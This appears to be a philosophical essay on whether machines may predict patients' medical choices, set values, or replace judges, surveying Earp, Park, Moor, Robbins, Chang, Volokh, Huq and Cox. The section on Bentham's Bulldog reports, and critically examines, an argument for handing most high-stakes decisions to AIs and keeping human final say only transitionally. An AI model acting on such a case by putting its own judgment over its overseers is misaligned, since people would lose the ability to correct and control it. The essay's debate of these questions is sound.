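Whether he keeps the last word depends on what happens when he disagrees. Suppose a machine concludes that an informed version of him would take the flat in his own street. It tells him about the transfer and the stairs, he understands, and he still refuses. A defender of idealization can treat the refusal as evidence that the machine was wrong about him. He then still has the last word, but only after hearing the reasons. But if the defender can always answer that the man is still not informed enough,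 no refusal will ever count, and he has lost the last word.

The first reading is more plausible, because it must be possible for a theory of what he wants to be wrong. That reading also requires care over how his agreement comes about, because a machine could win his approval by wearing him down or by mentioning only the facts that suit it. Approval given afterwards has a similar problem. If his children moved him into the village against his will and he came to love it, his later gratitude would show that he had been happy there, but not that he had wanted to go, and it could not supply the consent he never gave.

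## How well machines predict what a person would choose

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults cannot decide for themselves when an important medical decision is due. Somebody else has to choose for them, and for more than a decade ethicists have discussed whether a machine could help by predicting what the patient would have chosen.

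*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no advance directive (written instructions for her care), and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

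Many doctors and ethicists hold that a surrogate, the person who decides on a patient's behalf, should use substituted judgment. This means choosing what the patient would choose if she were able to, even if the surrogate thinks something else would be better for her. A surrogate who says "she would want the feeding to go on" is therefore making a claim about what the patient would choose, and that claim can be wrong.

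### How often families are right

In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in a hypothetical situation and their surrogates guessed the answers. The surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. When they were wrong, they had often assumed that the patient shared their own preferences, as Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) note in *I Wish I Knew*.

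How good 68 percent is depends on how much people's answers vary. Meier and colleagues studied 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners had answered the same survey. On three questions about medical treatment, 94.6 percent of participants would forgo life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to regain the ability to decide, 63.3 percent would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, and 59.1 percent would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. On average, people got 1.9 of their partner's three answers right. A stranger who gave the most common answer each time would have got about 2.2 right. Part of the gap may come from partners who chose "don't know", but living together evidently gave people little advantage on these questions. More than 80 percent nonetheless felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

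### From the population to the person

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, a statistical model that would estimate what treatment a patient with given characteristics would probably choose. It would draw on a large survey of people's age, religion, education and other characteristics, along with the treatment they would want in various situations. Rid and Wendler suggested that the estimate could inform a discussion between doctors and family, or serve as a "weak default" that a surrogate could set aside by objecting. It could also serve as a "strong default", which would come close to delegating the decision to the model, since the estimate would stand unless there were compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

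Patients seem open to preference predictors. In a survey by Wendler and colleagues, 78.9 percent of 1,169 respondents said they would want one used if an accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2 percent opposed it. The review that reports this result, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), found more published arguments against these tools than for them.

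A common complaint is that statistics about other people leave out the patient's own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, designed their personalized predictor to address this complaint. They would fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further, on the patient's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and similar material. The population model might predict that S would refuse artificial feeding because most young women like her would, while the personalized model might predict from her own writing that she would want it.

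### The first prototype

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built three simpler models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, which Meier and colleagues also used. One model used only demographic facts, another used information probably found in a medical record, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers split the data into five parts and tested the models on each part after training them on the other four. The best model averaged 70.6 percent accuracy, and all three did better than the participants' partners.

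In the same survey, a guess of "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63 to 65 percent of the time. In the sample of couples, 63.3 percent wanted resuscitation, and in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, which covers 1,469 participants, 65.2 percent did. The samples differ somewhat, but the best model was probably only five to seven percentage points more accurate than that guess. Language models have reached similar accuracy on a different task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 used a few of a person's choices between treatments to predict others, and was right 70.5 percent of the time.

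The resuscitation answers are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's predictions. Only 9.3 percent of participants knew that a 70-year-old who is resuscitated outside a hospital has at most a one-in-four chance of leaving hospital alive. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. A model that predicted every answer would therefore reproduce many choices that people might have changed if they had known the odds.

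### What accuracy cannot supply

By 2026, well over a dozen critiques of the personalized predictor had been published, although its designers had not yet finished a prototype. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answered the critiques at length in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

Starke and Jox, who went on to build the Swiss prototype, had argued that respecting patients means understanding their reasons, and that a language model cannot do this. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment in a coma with little hope of recovery, even if nobody knows exactly why. Other critics wanted the predictions to be certain, or at least much more accurate than those of families, before anyone spent money on the idea. Earp and colleagues answer that no surrogate offers certainty, and that a model only as accurate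 as a typical relative would still help patients who have no relatives.

Validation is a harder problem, and they concede most of it. No later outcome can confirm a prediction of what S would choose. She may have left no record of her views, and nobody can ask her now. If the doctors stop feeding her, she will die without having said whether they were right. Even if she recovered, her answer might differ from the one she would have given before her illness, which could have changed her deeply.

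They reply that the difficulty comes from the patient's condition and affects every method equally. Her husband's opinion can't be confirmed any more than the model's prediction can. They would therefore describe hypothetical situations to people who can still answer, and compare how well the model and the relatives predict their answers. Where possible, they would also study people close to losing capacity. These predictions would use only earlier data, and would be compared with what the people said shortly before losing capacity and, if they recovered, afterwards.

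This is a good answer to anyone who would trust the husband but reject the model because nobody can verify it. It still assumes that the better predictor for healthy people will also be better for the sick. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of related models, points out that preferences can change radically with illness, and that hindsight distorts survivors' later judgments. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 percent of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways nobody predicted. A husband who sat with S through an earlier illness might have noticed such a change, while a model trained on old emails would miss it. But Earp and colleagues note that a model could also include material from recent weeks when the family had not seen the patient. Nobody has tested whether families or models miss these changes more often.

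Another objection would apply even if predictions were perfectly accurate. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who signs a directive refusing artificial feeding has made a decision, while a prediction that she would refuse is only evidence of what she would decide. Funer and Hempeler conclude that AI developers should put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting their choices. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that would combine the two. The predictor would draft a directive, and the person would make it her own decision by editing and approving it while she still can.

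### Simulating people who can answer

Researchers have learned more about prediction from people who can check the results. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money, then repeated these tasks two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model each person's interview and told it to answer as that person would.

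An early version of the study became known for an accuracy of 85 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* explains that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If a woman repeats 80 percent of her answers and a model matches 68 percent of them, the model's normalized accuracy is 68 divided by 80, or 0.85, even though it got almost a third of her answers wrong.

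Dividing in this way is reasonable, because it would be unfair to blame a model for missing answers that the woman herself gave almost at random. But it also makes weak predictors look strong. In the current version of the study, which uses the model Claude Opus 5.5, participants repeated 79.5 percent of their answers. The table gives each method's accuracy, its normalized accuracy, and how much of the gap it closed between the score for always giving the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies that Park and colleagues report.

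| What the prediction used | Answers matched | Normalized accuracy | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |

A method that uses no information about the individual scores 0.75. The interview raises the score to 0.87, which closes about half the gap between 0.75 and a perfect score of 1.

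A model could predict a person's next answer more accurately than her last answer does, so people's own consistency is not a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question nine times out of ten and "no" otherwise, at random. Two of her answers will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that ignores her occasional "no" and always predicts "yes" will be right 90 percent of the time, for a normalized accuracy of about 1.10 (0.90 / 0.82).

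The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' choices in the economic games differed from the participants' real choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. Interviews did not help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake. That is a serious concern for a medical predictor trained on what a patient wrote when she was well.

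### Average people and particular people

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular person, usually built from a long record of their answers. One widely used collection covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. Twins built from it predicted people's answers correctly 71.7 percent of the time, a normalized accuracy of about 0.88.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, used these twins to reconstruct 12 behavioral studies. They found that the twins could reproduce the average effect of an experiment while revealing little about which people differed from the average. This is possible because averages don't depend on who gave which answer. Shuffling the twins' answers so that each person received somebody else's would leave the averages unchanged but remove any information about individuals. Accurate averages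 may be enough for a researcher who wants to know what most people would do, but S's family needs to know what S would choose.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several newer models on the same collection and obtained accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 percent. On single questions, however, the correlation between twins' and people's answers was mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks it was no higher than random answers might produce. The twins also chose more sensibly than people do. About 45 percent of people typically refuse the vaccine in one scenario, but the twins refused it between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the time, depending on which of five models ran them. Such a twin would consent on behalf of many patients who would have refused. Consenting might well be better for them, but substituted judgment requires the choice the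 patient would have made. There are signs of improvement, since one recent model reproduced 11 of 16 human biases while the others reproduced between five and seven.

Park and colleagues had better results with individuals. When their simulations used both interviews and surveys, they agreed with the real person 73 percent of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 64 percent of the time. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed more often with the uninformed simulation than with the real person. The most likely explanation for the better results is that Park and colleagues predicted attitudes from other attitudes, whereas many of the tasks Wang and colleagues reconstructed had no obvious connection with the information given to the twins. A medical predictor would probably do well for patients who had talked about illness and dying, and badly for those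 who never had.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's messages reveal what she wanted, her family should read the messages themselves, with their dates and context. If they don't, the model will rely on what it learned from other people and may still answer in her voice, so the family can't tell evidence from guesswork. Marchegiani would prefer an AI system that finds the relevant messages and shows them word for word.

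The second half of the dilemma is stronger than the first, which assumes that people can interpret the evidence as well as a model once they have it. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Families would have to make such inferences too, and they did poorly in the surrogate studies. Researchers could test that assumption by giving relatives the retrieved messages and comparing their guesses with a model's.

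### Where the answer key comes from

Joon Sung Park said of his study that the participants' answers "basically become our ground truth". Researchers also validate the Swiss prototype and the digital twins against what people say or do, and the tests that Earp and colleagues propose would do the same. This may seem to imply that humans must always have a part in judging what humans want.

People still have a role, but it is closer to a witness's than a judge's. The Swiss participants answered questions about themselves, and a computer could compare their answers with the model's predictions. They did not assess the model or decide anything about a patient. Once enough people have answered, a hospital could use the model for patients who never took the survey. Researchers do not always have to ask, because they can also learn from choices in games or from treatment decisions in medical records.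 The standard still comes from people, as it does for whether a joke is funny, but people could delegate every individual judgment to machines.

Developers would have to keep collecting data because treatments and attitudes change and, as Wang and colleagues warn, a correction worked out for one group of people may not hold for another. They would need new answers from some people at intervals, though not from every patient. Statistical tests would have to determine how few people are enough.

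A conscious patient has a larger role because her answer is also a decision, and no prediction can replace her consent. S can no longer make that decision. Unless she made it in advance, perhaps by naming a predictor she was willing to rely on, whoever speaks for her is reporting what she would choose, and nothing about that report requires a human to make it.

Someone also has to decide which human answers a model should be tested against. People may answer differently about resuscitation before and after they learn the odds of survival, so a model that predicts their choices might pass when tested against one set of answers and fail against the other. More survey data would show how much the two sets differ, but not which one a hospital should follow.

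## Whether machines may choose basic goals and values

In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that machines ought not to act as judges or psychiatrists, however accurate they became. He conceded that a computer could make judicial and psychiatric decisions and might sometimes get them right. But he thought a computer's intelligence was alien to human concerns, so it would reach those decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

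Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. Outsiders often misjudge a culture because they know too little about it, but an informed outsider can judge it well. Similarly, a computer never catches a bacterial infection, but it might be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor also found the word "bases" unclear, since it could mean a computer's inner workings or the reasons it gives for a decision, and Weizenbaum had not shown that either must be unacceptable. Moor could imagine a computer that supported its rulings with detailed precedents, or even with a superb theory of justice. He saw nothing impossible in this, though he thought it might never happen.

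### Ability, power and evidence

Moor separates the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, so showing that a machine has the ability does not settle whether anyone should give it the power. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only the president has the power, which comes from an election. Moor rejects the claim that computers never really decide anything because humans use them to decide. He answers that voters use a president too, and the president still makes decisions. His example of a machine with the ability is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring with experience until it beat a champion.

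Moor thought people have to investigate how well a computer makes each kind of decision. In 1979, he thought, nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decisions. He therefore disagreed both with the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were confident about progress, and with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought further progress was extremely unlikely.

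The evidence people need to judge a decision maker depends on how clear the standards are. Betting on horses has clear standards, because the horse either wins or doesn't. If someone keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Grading essays has fuzzier standards. Nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect grades, but a colleague can look at the reasons given for each one. Moor's example of a computer that could give reasons was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules and could show a doctor which ones had led to its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found 75 percent of its recommendations acceptable.

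Moor classed court rulings and psychiatric assessments as decisions with fuzzy standards, so he thought people could evaluate a computer's competence at them by examining its reasons, even without checking outcomes. This works only if people can tell good reasons from merely plausible ones, which gets harder as the machine's reasoning goes further beyond their own.

### The dubious maxims and the exception

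Moor next asked whether people should withhold any decisions from a competent computer, and considered three rules that he called "dubious maxims".

- **Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make.** Moor agreed that a computer that chose which shoe to put on first would be a pointless intrusion. But if a computer's diagnoses saved many more lives, people's wish to make the diagnoses themselves would not be a good enough reason to refuse.
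- **Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently.** Some work, such as prolonged space travel, is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it could be worth some loss of competence.
- **Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override.** Moor imagined self-driving cars that greatly reduced deaths, except that accidents soared whenever people took over. It would then be better to stop people from taking over.

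Moor rejected all three because following them could lead to worse results by people's own values. But judging results this way requires some values to start from, so he made one exception. He thought computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. By basic values he meant such things as human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. One reason was that basic values, by definition, can't be judged by further values. The other was that people want computers to serve human ends, so they would not want a computer to change those ends, for instance by promoting computers' welfare at the expense of humans'.

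The first reason doesn't favor humans, because if nothing exists to judge basic values by, nobody can show that either a computer or a person is competent to choose them. The second reason does favor humans, because it concerns whose goals they are. When people adopt a goal, adopting it makes it theirs, so in that respect the choice is constitutive. They might still be wrong about whether the goal is worth having, and Moor's definition cannot rule that out.

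Moor expected the exception to have little practical effect, since people rarely change their basic goals. He also limited his argument to computers that are not persons, and held that the people who use these computers remain responsible for asking how competent the machines are.

### Values inside ordinary decisions

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) doubts that anyone could obey Moor's exception. She suggests that people cannot keep the choice of values away from computers, because values are intertwined with how computers make decisions.

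Self-driving cars illustrate the difficulty. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how their software usually chooses a path. It scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight, and picks the path with the best total. Engineers adjust the weights until the car performs well in test scenarios, and in doing so they also set priorities among values. The weights affect how risk is distributed on every trip, though nobody claims that they express a defensible view of how to distribute it.

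Wang's other example concerns donated livers. Sending livers farther gives the sickest patients a better chance of getting one, but the longer journey can damage the organ. One possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Suppose one patient scores 38 for urgency and lives 900 miles away, while another scores 30 and lives 100 miles away. With a penalty of half a point per 100 miles, the first patient ranks higher, by 33.5 to 29.5. With a penalty of two points, the second ranks higher, by 28 to 20. The size of the penalty therefore determines who gets the liver, even though the program only does arithmetic and includes no assessment of fairness.

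Researchers simulated hundreds of such policies using American transplant records. They ruled out a policy if another did better in some respect and no worse in any other, for example by reducing deaths without making access less equal. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

So people cannot reserve value judgments for themselves by separating the decisions that involve values from those that don't. They can still keep the authority to set and revise priorities if they can see what those priorities are. The liver penalty is a single number that a committee can debate, but a language model's balance between candor and kindness comes from extensive training, and people may learn what it is only by watching the model's behavior.

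### Restricting machines to description

The philosopher Scott Robbins would keep machines out of evaluation altogether. Robbins's *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020) gives the example of software that labels images. "Man" and "black bag" are descriptions, "bad" is purely an evaluation, and "suspicious" is both, because it implies something about the man's behavior and condemns it. Robbins would let the software report that the man is alone and loitering, and leave it to a human to decide whether that makes him suspicious.

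Robbins gives four reasons for this restriction in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025). Two of them combine into one argument.

1. People should give a machine a task only if they can find out how well it does it.
2. People cannot check an evaluation against the facts, so they have to judge it by the considerations behind it.
3. Today's AI cannot supply the considerations that justify its evaluations.
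4. People therefore cannot find out how well AI evaluates, and should not ask it to.

The second premise applies equally to human evaluators. No later fact shows that a guard was right to find a man suspicious. Police records might show how often the people the guard stopped had committed a crime, but that would test the guard's predictions, and records could test a machine's predictions in the same way.

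The difference between human and machine therefore depends on the third premise, which is doubtful. A language model can write that the man tried the handles of four parked cars. Whether a person or a model wrote this, anyone can check it against the recording and decide whether it justifies suspicion. Robbins could reply that the stated reason may not be what produced the label, in which case it reveals little about how the model will label the next person. That is a serious problem, but it affects people too, as the shoppers choosing stockings showed. The premise is also about today's AI, so even if it is true, it supports keeping these judgments with humans for now, not permanently.

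Another of Robbins's reasons is that machines lack moral agency. If a guard calls a man suspicious only because he is Black, others can hold the guard accountable, which they could not do if software made the same judgment. Moor would hold whoever chose to use the software responsible. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes good when autonomous machines leave nobody responsible. That may be true when someone must choose among terrible options, but it does not help a man whom the police stop because of his race.

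Robbins's remaining reason is that machines that make value judgments could change people's values. If the police act on the software's labels, people may gradually come to use "suspicious" as the software does, even if each label is defensible on its own. Human critics and courts also change how people use such words, but a single model could apply the same standard in thousands of places at once. That is a good reason for people to review the model's standards regularly, but it's less clear that it justifies a ban.

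The restriction would also be hard to apply. "Loitering" is not a neutral description, because it suggests that the man has no good reason to be there. For AI judges, Robbins's rule would presumably allow the pharmacist's checklist but forbid asking a model which of two replies is better.

### Options on a par

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason for humans to choose that does not depend on how well machines evaluate. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

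Suppose a student is choosing between law and philosophy, and neither career seems better to her. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. But she might reasonably find that neither is better even with the higher salary, which would mean they were not equal to begin with.

Someone who can't decide between two careers may not know which is better, in which case a well-informed machine could tell her. Chang replies with a case in which ignorance seems not to matter. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie to see which is more delicious to her right now, and finds neither more delicious. Whipped cream improves the pie, but she still doesn't find it better than the sorbet. This example is convincing for desserts but less so for careers, because nobody knows how either career will turn out. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field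 think such choices can be hard even for someone who has all the facts, though a minority disagree.

Chang believes people can settle such a choice through commitment. If the student commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she gives herself a new reason to choose it, and may then have more reason to become a philosopher than a lawyer.

1. When two options are on a par, the reasons a person already has do not settle the choice.
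2. The person can settle it by committing to one option, which creates a new reason.
3. That reason comes from the person's own will.
4. A machine therefore cannot create it for them.

*Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, attributes this conclusion to Chang. She compares AI to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor. Medicine may be a good choice, but a child who always follows such advice becomes the person the parents wanted.

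In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make more and more choices for people. She wants designers to build machines that recognize hard choices, so that a human can take part in them. She thinks a machine should not settle a hard choice at random, because the way the options compare never justifies doing so.

Wang explains that most decision software would not detect a hard choice because it gives each option a single score, which always produces a winner or a tie. Suppose a program rates Lisbon 8 for cost and 6 for architecture, and Barcelona 5 and 9. With weights of 0.55 for cost and 0.45 for architecture, Lisbon wins by 7.1 to 6.8. With the weights reversed, Barcelona wins by 7.2 to 6.9. Wang suggests running several formulas with slightly different weights and treating the choice as hard when their results disagree. If Lisbon's cost rating rises from 8 to 8.2, Barcelona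 still wins under the second formula, so a small improvement does not settle the choice, as Chang's argument requires. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone would still have to decide which weights were acceptable.

People's choices can also mislead a machine that learns from them. A traveler who picks Lisbon may have already preferred it, come to prefer it by thinking it over, or picked it arbitrarily, but the record of the choice is the same in each case. An AI judge trained on people's choices between pairs of answers could therefore learn a ranking that those people never had.

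Wang does not think humans should make every hard choice. A self-driving car that handed each one to its driver would be dangerous, and picking arbitrarily between two holidays seems fine. People have used software for decades without expecting it to recognize hard choices. Wang thinks it would be a double standard to object to AI just because it can't recognize them either, although AI's wider uses and looser supervision make the problem more serious.

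### Committing on someone's behalf

People can authorize others to use some of their powers, so the student might let a machine commit for her. It could accept a place at law school and pay the deposit, and she would then have obligations to the school. But Chang distinguishes commitments from promises, which need someone else to receive them. A person makes a commitment alone and can undo it a moment later. The machine could bind the student to a course, but she would have to come to care about it herself, just as a victim has to overcome her own resentment.

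This need not prevent delegation. The student could commit to law after the machine had chosen it, as people often do with jobs and towns they ended up in by chance. She could also let a machine choose her holidays and save her effort for decisions that matter more to her. Chang allows that people may drift into one option without committing to it, though she calls that "a shame". If the options are on a par, the machine has not picked a worse one, but the student may lose the chance to shape her own life by choosing. That is a reason for machines to offer her such choices, but not a reason to ban them from choosing when she would rather not.

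Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* draws on Chang and concludes that whether to delegate a decision depends on its structure and the values involved, rather than on the stakes. This would explain why people might let a machine read a cancer scan but want to choose their own careers, even though a mistake about the scan could be far worse.

Public decisions are more complicated because no one person's will can settle them. If two liver policies are on a par, a society needs some procedure for deciding together before it can commit itself to equal access or to fewer deaths. The case for human choice then depends on who has the authority to decide for everyone. Chang's theory still supports Moor's exception better than Moor's own first reason did. If two priorities are on a par, no correct order exists for a more competent judge to discover, so somebody has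 to choose one. But this supports the exception only for values that really are on a par, and some of people's present priorities may be wrong.

### Letting machines correct human values

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should let machines correct such errors. The essay, a personal guest post written during a visit to the research organization Forethought, proposes handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. The author worries about AIs that care only about profit and about AIs that permanently preserve the moral beliefs of people alive today.

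History gives some support for that worry. Past societies persecuted minorities, fought needless wars and approved of torture. The author thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid grave moral error. One possible error is ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never thought about. Another would be neglecting conscious digital minds, if they come to exist and greatly outnumber humans.

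Moor's example of something a computer must never do was promoting computers' welfare at humans' expense. Bentham's Bulldog thinks giving more weight to digital minds could be moral progress, and that banning it could be another case of people neglecting those unlike them. Moor was writing only about computers that are not persons, so the two could agree about the machines of 1979. But they would disagree about whether humans alone should decide when computers have become persons.

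The author also argues that people cannot keep their values as they are without doing something terrible. Permanently fixing today's values would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing theirs on every later society. Without such fixing, values will drift over long periods toward whichever ones spread most easily. The author thinks it would be better for careful reflection to guide the change.

People could also change their values by arguing with one another, as they did when they turned against slavery. Bentham's Bulldog expects this to be too slow, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and technology might settle the future before human values catch up. This prediction could be right, but it supports making human deliberation faster and better as well as handing the choice to machines.

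The proposal makes a handover conditional on strong evidence of alignment, stable preferences, a record of good decisions on smaller matters such as running a company, and AIs that will not make their own values permanent. Governments might also require leading models from several companies to agree on a plan, so that no company could impose its own values. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

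Skill at philosophy is the hardest condition to verify. The essay suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans, and building tests of philosophical ability. But it also stresses that philosophers disagree about the questions that matter most. Some believe the best population is the one with the most total well-being. Others believe adding a life is good only if its well-being is above a certain level. The first group's ideal world might be full of lives below that level, and the second group would then consider it bad. Philosophers could judge whether an AI argued carefully about this, but they have no agreed answer to compare with its conclusion. When asked how people would know that the AI had found a moral truth, the author answers that they could ask it once they were confident of its philosophical ability, but that confidence would depend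 on the same philosophers' judgments and tests.

If there are no moral truths, the author would have AIs seek a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of people would come to favor total well-being, 30 percent a second theory and 20 percent a third, the AIs would decide as a parliament with those shares of seats would. Human judgment would still be the standard, because the AIs would be estimating what people would conclude, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. If there are moral truths, humans and machines could both be wrong about them, and the fact that a value is ours would be a weaker reason to protect it. Even then, Chang's theory would leave a role for commitment, because several very good futures might be on a par, and a perfect reasoner could not discover which was best.

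The essay also considers letting people keep the final decision and use AIs only as advisers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts this for a transitional period but not permanently, because once AIs decide better than people, the AIs will usually be right when the two disagree. That argument would apply to any judgment that machines make better than people do, not only to judgments about values.

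## The argument that the better judge should always be preferred

If a court keeps a human judge when a machine would judge better, more people will lose cases they should have won. The strongest argument for handing every kind of judgment to machines starts from this harm.

1. People have a claim to a good decision, and who makes it matters only if that affects how good it is.
2. On every kind of question, machines can come to decide better than people do.
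3. People should therefore hand over every kind of judgment once machines make it better.

Legal scholars have done the most to develop the claim about what people are entitled to, usually by imagining that a machine replaces a judge.

### Testing the ruling instead of the judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) argues that people should accept a program as a judge if it writes good enough opinions, however it produces them. He proposes a test named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. The program and, say, ten average judges would each write opinions in the same set of cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would grade the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average human participant, because it would be replacing an average judge. A program meant for the Supreme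 Court would be compared with stronger judges, since presidents usually choose justices from among experienced appellate judges.

The panel would ask which opinions persuaded it. Volokh prefers this to asking which are fair, wise or correct, because people disagree about those things and one reader may find several answers defensible. He thinks readers persuaded by an opinion can't sensibly call its author a bad judge, since they believe its result is correct. For questions of fact, he would check the contestants' answers against what happened. They would watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organizers know this, for instance because decisive evidence turned up later.

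Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. A program would first draft opinions for a human judge to review. If judges almost never had to revise the drafts, the program could start deciding cases itself, much as a law firm stops reviewing every brief an associate writes once the associate becomes a partner. Businesses could try AI arbitrators before any court required people to accept an AI judge. In a lecture reported in Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, Volokh said it would be hard to justify preferring judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

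The weakest part of the proposal is its reliance on persuasion. Volokh's program would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the most persuasive of these. If the wrong result were easier to defend, the program would choose it and the panel might agree. Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation. But they learned to resist human lawyers, and a program might be far more persuasive than any lawyer they had faced.

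### A right to a better decision

Aziz Huq made a related argument in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Cox's *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) treats it as the leading example of what she calls the Better Decision Argument. Huq points out that people already shape every machine decision, because they design the system and choose its aims. Those who demand a human decision therefore want human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has classified someone. Huq questions what a human adds then, since human officials are biased too and can violate an applicant's dignity by treating them as a number just as easily as a program can. He concludes that objections about bias and dignity support a right to a well-calibrated decision, which a machine might provide.

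Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her file. The mistake stood until one conscientious person looked into it. Huq argues that human review helps in such cases in the short term, but that improving the system may prevent more errors in the long run. Later improvements would not have helped Taylor, who needed her own file corrected. She had a strong claim to a second review, but a separate program that reliably caught such errors could have provided it.

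Huq exempted ethical and other morally charged judgments from the better-decision argument, and wrote that machines could not "(yet?)" resolve political questions such as how to distribute benefits. Cox observes that this exception rested partly on technical limits. Language models can now write plausible moral arguments and judicial opinions, so if ability were the only obstacle, the argument would eventually apply to the exempted judgments too.

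### When people are unsure what better means

Cox rejects the better-decision argument, but she also rejects what she considers the strongest argument for human judges, that only they can give the real reasons for their rulings. She imagines a Judge Mann who is evenly divided between two legal theories. The case before him is obvious under either theory, but the two favor opposite sides. With nothing else to go on, he can reasonably flip a coin. He should not admit this in his opinion, though, because the case is not a coin toss under either theory. He will instead publish the winning theory's reasons, which did not decide the case. A conscientious human judge may therefore fail to give the explanation that people demand of machines.

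Cox objects to the better-decision argument because of normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do even when all the facts are known. The argument depends on people knowing what a better decision is, or being able to pick a standard and build it into the machine. She gives two examples of how picking the most probable theory can go wrong.

In one case, two theories are almost equally probable. Under the more probable theory, a ruling for the defendant is permissible, but under the other it is a mistake. A ruling for the plaintiff would be permissible under both. A machine that consulted only the more probable theory might still rule for the defendant.

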